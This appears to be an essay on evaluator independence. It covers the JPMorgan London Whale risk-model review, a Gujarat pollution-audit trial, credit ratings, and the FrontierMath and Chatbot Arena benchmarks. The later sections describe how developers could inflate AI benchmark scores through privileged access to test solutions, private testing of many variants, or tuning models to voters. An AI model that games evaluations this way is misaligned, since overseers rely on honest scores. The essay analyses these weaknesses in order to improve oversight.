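JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of the bank's surplus deposits. Its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether borrowers default. In 2012 this portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. The trades were large enough to move the market and became known as the "London Whale" trades. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which also draws on the findings of the bank's own task force.

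JPMorgan limited its traders' risk using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day. According to its OCC examiner, the bank calculated VaR by averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. The VaR limit was $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole bank. On 16 January 2012, the office's trades caused both limits to be exceeded.

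By then the office had a new VaR model almost ready. Its designer was Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders and had never built a VaR model before. He reported to Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw trading in the portfolio and had asked for the model.

Both men thought the old model exaggerated the risk, and they had some evidence. Losses should have exceeded VaR on about five days in every hundred, but Hagan said the bank's losses had not done so once in the previous year. They had another motive for replacing it. In December Martin-Artajo had sent his boss a plan to reduce the figure that determined how much capital the bank needed for the office's investments. More than half of the reduction was to come from changing models.

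The model needed approval from the Model Review Group, part of the bank's risk division. On 20 January risk staff told top executives that they expected approval by the end of the month and that the new model would cut the office's VaR by 44%. On 23 January Dimon and the chief risk officer raised the bank's VaR limit to $140 million until 31 January. The same day, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

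The review group found mathematical and operational problems, and noted that staff would calculate VaR by hand on spreadsheets, which it called "error prone". It asked the developers for plans to fix the problems, with dates. The developers never set the dates, and the group approved the model anyway on 30 January. The bank applied it to trading from 27 January, and the office's VaR for that day dropped from $132 million to $66 million.

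The fixes were never made, and the reviewers had missed other errors. Part of the model had never been reviewed. The spreadsheet also contained an arithmetic error, according to a passage of the task force report quoted by New Statesman (2013). To measure how much a rate had changed, it was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead.

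Suppose a rate rises from 2% to 3%. The change is one percentage point and the average is 2.5%, so the relative change should be 40%. Dividing by the sum, 5%, gives 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the mistake halved every change. The task force thought the mistake had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR.

With VaR apparently so low, the traders had plenty of room under their limit. Someone had recommended cutting the limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. On 6 April the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May.

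It is hard to say how much of the loss the model caused. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the portfolio could not have tripled without it, and Dimon told Congress that the model had let the traders take more risk. But the bank had just raised a VaR limit that was constraining the traders, and the office later breached other risk limits repeatedly. If the reviewers had rejected the model, executives might have raised the VaR limit again.

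### The three conditions at JPMorgan

The reviewers did not work for the traders, so they would have passed a simple check of reporting lines. However, the whole bank had a reason to want the model approved. Its temporary limit was about to expire, and its top executives had already heard that approval was coming. If the reviewers had refused, the bank would probably have had to extend the higher limit or make the traders sell. The task force found "some evidence" that this pressure made the reviewers hurry, and said they may have become more willing to overlook operational flaws.

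**Competence.** The reviewers were right about the spreadsheets, so they had at least some of the necessary skill. But they did only limited back-testing (comparing a model's past estimates with actual outcomes) because the investment office lacked the data for more. The task force found that they did not compare the old and new models' results, although the bank normally ran two models side by side for several months before switching.

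A comparison would have raised the obvious question of why the new VaR was half the old figure, when Hagan's own written description of his method said it would generally produce a higher one. He later told the subcommittee that he was "very surprised" by the size of the drop. Asking that question did not take rare expertise, so lack of time or will seems a better explanation for the failure to ask it than lack of ability.

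**Influence.** On paper the group had plenty, since the bank was not supposed to use a VaR model without its approval. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until it has resolved them, except under very tight constraints. By approving the model first and asking for repairs later, the group gave up its main means of getting the repairs done. (The investment office could have made a fair case for an "urgent business need" under the 2026 guidance, though it would still have needed to consider controls.)

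A separate team of quantitative researchers at the bank had even less influence. In early March they calculated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year under severe market stress. The estimate matched the eventual loss partly by luck, because the traders kept adding to the portfolio, but it was a good warning. The investment office's chief market risk officer told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked "like garbage".

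Some of the office's risk managers told the task force that they did not feel independent enough to ask hard questions. The office's chief risk officer was new and still "learning the role" while the traders built their positions, according to a passage of the task force report quoted in CFO magazine.

The Model Review Group would therefore have passed a test of organisational separation but failed a test of the rigour of its challenge. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months by then and did not prevent this failure. The OCC, which had co-written the guidance, received copies of the bank's emails about the new model and asked no questions. It called the bank's management of its VaR models "unsafe and unsound" only after the losses.

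### Can anyone judge effectiveness in advance?

The main objection to the doctrine is that people may be able to judge whether a challenge was effective only in hindsight. If the credit market had moved in the traders' favour, few people would have looked into the Model Review Group's work. Even a thorough review can miss a flaw that later costs billions.

Supervisors look at records of the review rather than at how the model turned out. *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco to banks in its region, summarises the signs of good validation as critical review by knowledgeable, objective people and action on the problems they identify. Reviewers' questions, their disputes with developers, the conditions they attach to approval and the decisions they change all leave records before anyone knows how the model will perform.

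At JPMorgan, an examiner who asked for the records on 30 January 2012 could have learned that:

- the model's designer worked for the traders whose risk it would measure
- approval would end a breach of the bank's limits
- the reviewers had listed problems, but there were no dates for fixing them
- nobody had compared the new model's results with the old one's
- the designer had predicted a higher VaR, and the bank expected a much lower one.

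Together these were ample reason to delay the model. None of them depends on knowing about the loss, so the hindsight objection fails in this case.

It has more force when the records look good. Records show the questions reviewers asked, but not the ones they should have asked. Nobody had noticed the faulty division, so no record of a dispute would have revealed it. Finding it would have required checking the formula or redoing the calculation. A record with few changes may mean that the reviewers were timid or that the developers did good work.

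Reviewers who know that examiners count objections can raise trivial ones that developers will readily accept. They can also tidy up their records, as KPMG's auditors did when they knew which audits inspectors would choose. Records are therefore more useful for detecting a weak review than for confirming a strong one.

### How far this applies to AI safety teams

Bank supervisors have not extended their guidance to generative AI even inside banks, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because an AI developer's safety team, like a bank's validators, tests something that colleagues have built and want to use. The release deadlines that worry Brundage and colleagues also resemble the deadline at JPMorgan.

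An outsider could use the three conditions to question a developer. Does the safety team report to the executive in charge of the launch, and do its members hold shares that would rise in value because of it? Does the team have enough time, computing power and specialists to test the model properly? Has the company ever delayed, restricted or changed a release because the team objected?

The last question is probably the most revealing, because a history of costly delays is much harder to fake than a reassuring organisation chart. It is also useful for judging outside evaluators such as METR, whose review led Anthropic to revise a risk report.

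A bank, however, can compare its VaR with its actual profit or loss every trading day, and will soon notice if losses exceed the estimate too often. A safety team that judges a catastrophe very unlikely gets almost no feedback of this kind. It could be badly wrong for years without anyone finding out, so there is little chance to learn whether a good record of challenge goes with good judgement.

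AI models are also harder to inspect. A reviewer could have checked Hagan's formulas one at a time, but nobody can yet read through a large language model's calculations and establish how it will behave. Bank supervisors have met a milder version of this problem. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and other agencies accept that for some models, it may be more practical to compare them with other models or measure their interpretability (how well people can understand their workings) than to examine the theory. Safety teams have to rely heavily on behavioural tests, whose results depend on how much effort goes into elicitation.

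The biggest difference is who can see the records. Bank supervisors can accept in-house validators partly because examiners can read the validators' files and question them. Most people who rely on an AI developer's safety claims can do neither. They may know that a safety team exists and that it approved a release, which is about as much as an outsider could have known of JPMorgan's Model Review Group in January 2012. To make the bank standard usable, a developer would have to show its safety team's objections, including those that managers overruled, to someone outside the company.

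## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

JPMorgan's model reviewers might have done better in January 2012 under other arrangements, but there is no way to test that. The studies of accounting fees couldn't show the effect of a different payer either, because the client paid for the audit in every case they compared. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat made such a comparison possible by changing who chose and paid the auditors at about half of a group of factories, picked at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

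### The ordinary system

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required many of the state's more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send its report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

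The formal safeguards were strict. Each audit team needed degrees in fields such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, a stricter rule than the American one for accountants, which requires only the partners to rotate. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. If a plant filed no report, the board could close it or cut off its electricity.

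Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor or pay only for a favourable report. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that stayed in the old system during the trial paid 24,000 rupees on average, but visiting a typical textile plant three times and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

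### How the trial worked

The researchers ran the trial with the board in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one.

The reform had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers allocated auditors to plants at random, and each plant had to use the one it was given.
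- **Fixed fees from a central pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, whatever they reported. The money came from funds raised for the study, so the plants did not pay.
- **Backchecks.** Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. They came unannounced, measured the same pollutants at the same points and used the same methods. Auditors knew this might happen.
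- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers then had two sets of readings for plants in both groups, one from the auditor and one from a college team with no reason to favour anyone.

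### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke. In the backchecks, 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also bunched suspiciously, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings.

A clean report under this system was almost no evidence that a plant met the limit. Out of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report on particulates, but 59 were over the limit. Even if all seven plants that auditors reported were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 with clean reports. A plant with a clean report therefore had at least a 56% chance of being over the limit, compared with 59% for a plant that nobody had audited.

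Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so some plants may have run more cleanly on the day. That could explain part of the gap, but not why so many readings were just below the limit, since a plant can't control its emissions that precisely.

The reform closed most of the gap:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
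| Backcheck particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The last row shows the main result, a fall of about 80% in false reports of compliance. Some false reporting clearly continued, since auditors in the reformed system still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the backchecks found.

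An obvious worry is that the better terms attracted better auditors. But in the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. (A stricter comparison, which subtracts the backcheck from each reading, points the same way for these firms, but it uses much less data and could be due to chance.)

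This result is a problem for anyone who judges evaluators by their track record. The same firm, using the same methods in the same season, reported fairly honestly on one client and much less honestly on another. Its record at plants that could not dismiss it would have been a poor guide to its reports on plants that could dismiss it.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

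The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had a history of violations and high readings.

Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

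Honest auditing therefore reduced pollution only where someone was ready to act on the findings. This is the same "influence" condition found in bank supervision. If the board had never punished anyone, the auditors might still have become just as accurate, but pollution would not have fallen.

The same economists also tested whether more visits by the board's own inspectors, whom the plants neither choose nor pay, would improve compliance. In an experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimate that inspections the board targets itself reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random checks give a fair sample, so they are a good way to measure how often auditors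 misreport, but a regulator that wants to catch the worst polluters does better to target its inspections. For the same reason, it makes sense that American audit inspectors select some audits by risk and others at random.

### Which part of the reform made the difference?

The researchers chose at random which plants came under the reform, so we can be fairly confident that it caused auditors to report more honestly. It is much harder to say which part of the reform did so, because every plant in the reformed group got all of it. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally changed the auditor's position, which is what a structure test examines. The backchecks tested the work itself, and the bonus rewarded its accuracy.

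Duflo and colleagues say they had too few plants to test the parts separately, and that some would probably fail alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. If someone checked their work but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling would be tempted to make up the numbers.

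Two results give clues about the separate effects. Pollution readings in the reformed group drifted down during the first year, presumably because plants were getting cleaner, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. There was no such jump in the old system. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, although it started everywhere at once, so something else may have changed at the same time. The bonus can't explain the whole effect, because the two groups differed from the first season, a year before it began.

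The other evidence comes from the old system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors. Auditors seem to have become more accurate when one of their clients' plants had recently been backchecked. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that a credible chance of being caught helps somewhat by itself.

Higher pay is a less likely explanation. The researchers estimated that taking readings instead of inventing them would have cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher. Most auditors therefore did not gain financially from doing honest work in the reformed system.

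So both pieces of evidence concern checks and rewards for accuracy, and neither isolates the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. The trial is strong evidence that an evaluator's incentives affect its findings and that a regulator can change those incentives within a season, but weaker evidence that separating the evaluator from the client would be enough.

### What Gujarat did next

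Gujarat has since run something close to the missing experiment, though without a control group. The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in 2015, after the High Court agreed. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. The new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

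The backchecks, in which teams were to repeat auditors' measurements, did not happen as planned. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which helped to fund the trial, found that officials were still reading through the reports themselves instead of sending out teams. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. Unlike the structural reforms, which needed new software and a fee schedule, backchecks need trained people to visit factories every year.

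India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 for a 2022 review of air pollution control in Gujarat. The review's *Other important issues* chapter describes large gaps in the reports. Only six included an estimate of the total quantity of air pollution a plant emitted, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some readings didn't match the board's inspection data. The board had not questioned the auditors about the missing figures, and the public could not see the reports.

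This looks like random assignment without much rigour, but it doesn't prove that the reform failed. The 26 plants included refineries and power stations, which are very different from the textile factories in the trial. The board had also never told auditors to estimate total emissions for some of the largest polluters. The CAG did not measure how often auditors falsely reported compliance, so it is unclear whether the 80% improvement lasted.

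The national government has adopted part of the idea. Rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require environmental auditors throughout India to be assigned at random, and bar them from auditing relatives, companies in which they have a financial interest, or their own earlier work. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also refer twice to audits that a project's owner assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

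### Credit ratings and the argument from reputation

Credit rating agencies are a good test of whether famous evaluators, which may have more reputation to lose than Gujarat's small audit firms, would behave better. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A few large agencies dominate the business, and the company issuing a bond normally chooses the agency and pays for the rating.

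*An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness of Issuer-Paid vs. Investor-Paid Ratings* summarises the defence of this arrangement, which is that an agency's whole business depends on investors trusting its ratings, so no single fee is worth the risk of losing that trust.

Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the change. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but they rose once issuers paid, and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that would bring in higher fees or came from weaker borrowers, where an agency would gain most from being generous.

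Higher ratings may be justified if issuers give more private information to the agencies they pay, since an agency that knows more may have good reason to be less cautious. Issuer-paid ratings seem to have become better at predicting defaults after the change, relative to investor-paid ones, which supports this explanation. Private information could also matter most for weaker borrowers, but it is less obvious why it would raise ratings more where fees are higher. The fee pattern therefore still points to a conflict of interest.

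Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies that fit that reading. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that handled new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The agency had the skill to rate these securities better, much as Arthur Andersen had specialists who understood Enron's accounts.

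The reputation argument rests on a mistaken comparison between one fee and the whole business. A large bank brings many securities to be rated, and Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agency stood to lose a stream of fees immediately, while any damage to its reputation would come years later, when the bonds defaulted.

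A good reputation was worth something to auditors even in Gujarat. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that a few auditors did good work in a generally poor market. These auditors seem to have earned more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suspect that the good auditors used their standing with the regulator to protect selected clients. However, too few auditors found a good reputation worthwhile for the system to be reliable.

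Charging investors again would not remove every conflict either. An investor who already owns a bond wants it to be rated highly. In the experiments reported in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings favoured their investor client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the ratings.

Almost anyone willing to pay for an evaluation cares how it turns out, so it is more promising to let the evaluated company pay while someone else picks the evaluator. Gujarat has done this since 2015, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a version for AI in which developers pay into a common fund. The trial did not test this arrangement, because the plants in the reformed group paid nothing. Still, a fixed fee that a plant can't withhold should give it little influence over the auditor.

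### Why AI evaluators are harder to check

A pollution reading is a number that can be compared with a legal limit, and two competent teams using the same equipment a few days apart should get similar results. Backchecks and accuracy bonuses depend on this repeatability, because they need a second reading that everyone accepts as close to the truth. The whole reform cost only about $1,300 per plant.

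AI evaluators can repeat some tests in much the same way, such as scoring a model on a fixed set of questions. But many of the important questions have no agreed measure. Suppose one evaluator finds that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, and a second, after more elicitation, finds that it can. The first may have been lenient, unskilled or short of time, and the two results alone aren't enough to tell which. There is also no accepted limit on how much a model may help, equivalent to the limit on particulates. Kalkar and colleagues describe evaluation methods as still maturing, and would pay evaluators for following an approved plan rather than for reaching the right answer.

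Pollution also varies in ways that a few samples can capture, whereas an AI model might behave well in thousands of tests and fail badly in a rare situation that nobody tried. Two honest evaluators could therefore agree and both be wrong.

Random assignment is also harder for AI evaluations. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms doing standard work, so it mattered little which one audited a textile plant. Few organisations can test a leading AI model for dangerous abilities, and they have different specialities. A regulator that assigned them at random could easily send a cybersecurity team to assess biological risks. If it matched evaluators to the task instead, the same two or three might get the work every time, and they would get to know the developer well.

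## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena: AI tests with ties to the companies they rank

Some AI tests produce a score that a second team can check, as college teams checked pollution readings in Gujarat. Two of the best known, FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena, had ties to the companies they ranked. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for and owned. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote, let companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only one version's score.

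### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test made up of hundreds of new problems written by mathematicians. The problems would typically take a specialist several hours, and in some cases days. A computer can mark each answer right or wrong. Nobody had published the problems, so models should not have been able to learn the answers in training. Leading models scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

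On 20 December, OpenAI announced its new model o3 and said it had scored just over 25%. Only then did Epoch tell the public that OpenAI had supported FrontierMath. It did not explain the terms until January, after one of its contractors complained online that the mathematicians writing the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* lists these terms:

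- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, apart from the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch planned to hold back.
- Epoch can test any company's model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement. Epoch asked before the November launch, and OpenAI agreed only in time for the o3 announcement.

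Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. That explains why contributors did not know that OpenAI was involved. Many did not know that any AI company was involved, though the contract allowed Epoch to tell them so.

The 50 problems were to be a holdout set, test material that an evaluator withholds from a developer. If a model does much better on the problems its developer has solutions for than on the holdout set, the developer may have trained it on those solutions. Epoch was still finalising the set in January 2025, so the set could not have been used to check o3's December score.

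Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and OpenAI said it had not used them to guide o3's development. Outsiders could not check either statement. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, by running it on many experimental models and keeping the changes that raise the score.

### Two scores for o3

After OpenAI released o3, Epoch ran its own test of the model. On 18 April 2025 it published a score of about 10%, less than half the figure OpenAI had announced, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

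There are several possible reasons for the gap:

ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the public version for speed and everyday use, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana.

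Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer or used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and work in steps).

OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch used a later set of 290, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between their scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later set included all 180 earlier problems and o3 had failed every new one, those 45 answers would still have given it a score of about 16%.

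Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement included two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. He did not know exactly how OpenAI had obtained the higher score, but was fairly sure that no member of the public could get the same performance from the model. A smaller model, o3-mini, had a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

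The 25% score may well have been accurate for the model and settings OpenAI used, but Epoch's figure would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the public version.

### Did OpenAI's money affect the results?

FrontierMath clearly failed a test of organisational separation. OpenAI, one of the companies being ranked, had paid for the benchmark, owned it, had exclusive access to most of the answers and could keep its own involvement secret. Epoch still published a score well below the one OpenAI had advertised, at a time when OpenAI had commissioned it to write a harder set of problems, called Tier 4.

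This is good evidence of Epoch's candour, though disagreeing with OpenAI was not especially risky. OpenAI had already published a similar low score, and Epoch offered innocent explanations for the difference. The contract also left Epoch free to publish whatever it found.

Epoch did the same with another paying company, xAI, which hired it in July 2025 to test the model Grok 4. Epoch published a Tier 4 score of 2%, though connection failures on 8 of the 48 problems probably lowered the score. Epoch says it signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full editorial control.

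The holdout set later allowed a more direct check on whether OpenAI's access had inflated its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for the OpenAI model GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (the original problems) | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

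The model did better on the problems with known solutions in one set and worse in the other, but Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI had simply trained the model on the solutions. But the holdout set is too small to rule out a modest advantage. With 53 problems held back, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 15 percentage points in Tiers 1–3.

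OpenAI's gap on FrontierMath also seems unusual. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, with its measurements for models released between 2023 and 2025, and most agreed closely.

FrontierMath had a more serious problem, errors in its questions, that had no obvious connection to its funding. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Some earlier scores were probably too low, because a correct solution can be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Cutting every tie to OpenAI would not have fixed the errors. Epoch deserves some credit for looking for them and publishing what it found.

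### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI has acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI promised to own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and disclose funding without being asked. OpenAI kept its access to the original problems.

By September 2026 the test had become too easy for the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 98% score on the corrected Tier 4. Epoch declared the tier saturated once AI models had collectively solved every problem in it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

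Epoch now also tests models on problems that no mathematician has solved. Its *Open Problems* benchmark, launched in July 2026 according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), uses programs to check proposed solutions. Any company can pay for access to these programs on the same terms, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* rules out exclusive deals. Using unsolved problems largely removes the earlier concern about funders' access, because there is no answer key for them to see.

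For a related benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. A system must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The best score was 3%, from GPT-6 Astra, so the test can still measure much more progress.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The models can't be compared by their share of wins alone, since some face tougher opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports teams. It gives each AI model a strength, and estimates the chance that A beats B as:

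**strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)**

A model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three votes out of four. Arena converts these strengths into scores similar to chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

The method assumes that the votes behind a model's score are a fair sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that Arena's rules broke this assumption. A company could enter several unnamed variants of a model, see their scores privately, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished.

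The researchers analysed about two million votes and separately collected a sample of battles between January and March 2025. In that sample they identified 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories.

Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. A test of organisational separation would therefore have counted against the critics too. But they also tested their argument on the real ranking by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

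### How the best of several scores inflates a ranking

Suppose a company enters five identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Each copy faces different voters and requests, so by luck they score 1187, 1194, 1200, 1206 and 1213. The average is 1200, but the company publishes 1213. A rival enters a model with a true score of 1205 once and gets 1205. The weaker model now ranks higher, although every voter was honest and Arena counted every vote correctly.

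The margins of error on Cohere's two copies were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a typical random error (a standard deviation) of about 10 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, choosing the best of several identical copies inflates the score by these amounts on average:

| Copies tested | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
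| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few copies. More votes also help, because they reduce the random error.

Real variants are not identical, so the winner is usually somewhat better as well as luckier. If the variants' true scores vary about as much as the random errors, the best of ten will score about 22 points above average, and half of that lead will be real. Singh and colleagues entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

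Even a genuine difference in Arena scores may not mean that a model is more useful elsewhere. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta had customised the Llama 4 model it ranked to appeal to human voters, and should have made this clearer, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. Arena added the ordinary downloadable version to its tests and promised to tighten its rules.

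### Who gets the data

Companies also receive data from the battles their models take part in, including the requests people type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Companies get more data when they enter more variants and when their models appear more often. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

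To measure the effect of Arena data, the researchers trained versions of a small model with different amounts of it. They compared each version with a model from Meta on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, and the win rate rose to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training examples. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Training on Arena data seems to have made the model better at Arena's kind of request but not better in general.

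### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of this in its published response. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it had tested more unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 than for xAI or OpenAI. It also promised to state "explicitly" that every company could test several variants, which suggests that this was unclear in the earlier policy.

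Arena was right to criticise the study's simulation of how much private testing raises scores. The result depends on how widely the researchers assume the variants' scores vary, and their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By the method used for the table above, the inflation for 50 copies would fall from 22 points to about 14 with 3,000 votes, so Arena's figure is plausible. An 11-point advantage is small, but it could easily move a model past one or two competitors.

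The two sides' figures for open models were closer than they seemed. Arena said these models made up 40.9% of its battles, and accused the researchers of putting the figure at 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% as the share of data for fully open-source models only, and adding the 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. Arena also objected that an AI judge had marked the ArenaHard answers, so the training experiment did not show how much a model would gain in the live ranking. That is a fair limitation, though the paper reports that ArenaHard results follow the live rankings closely.

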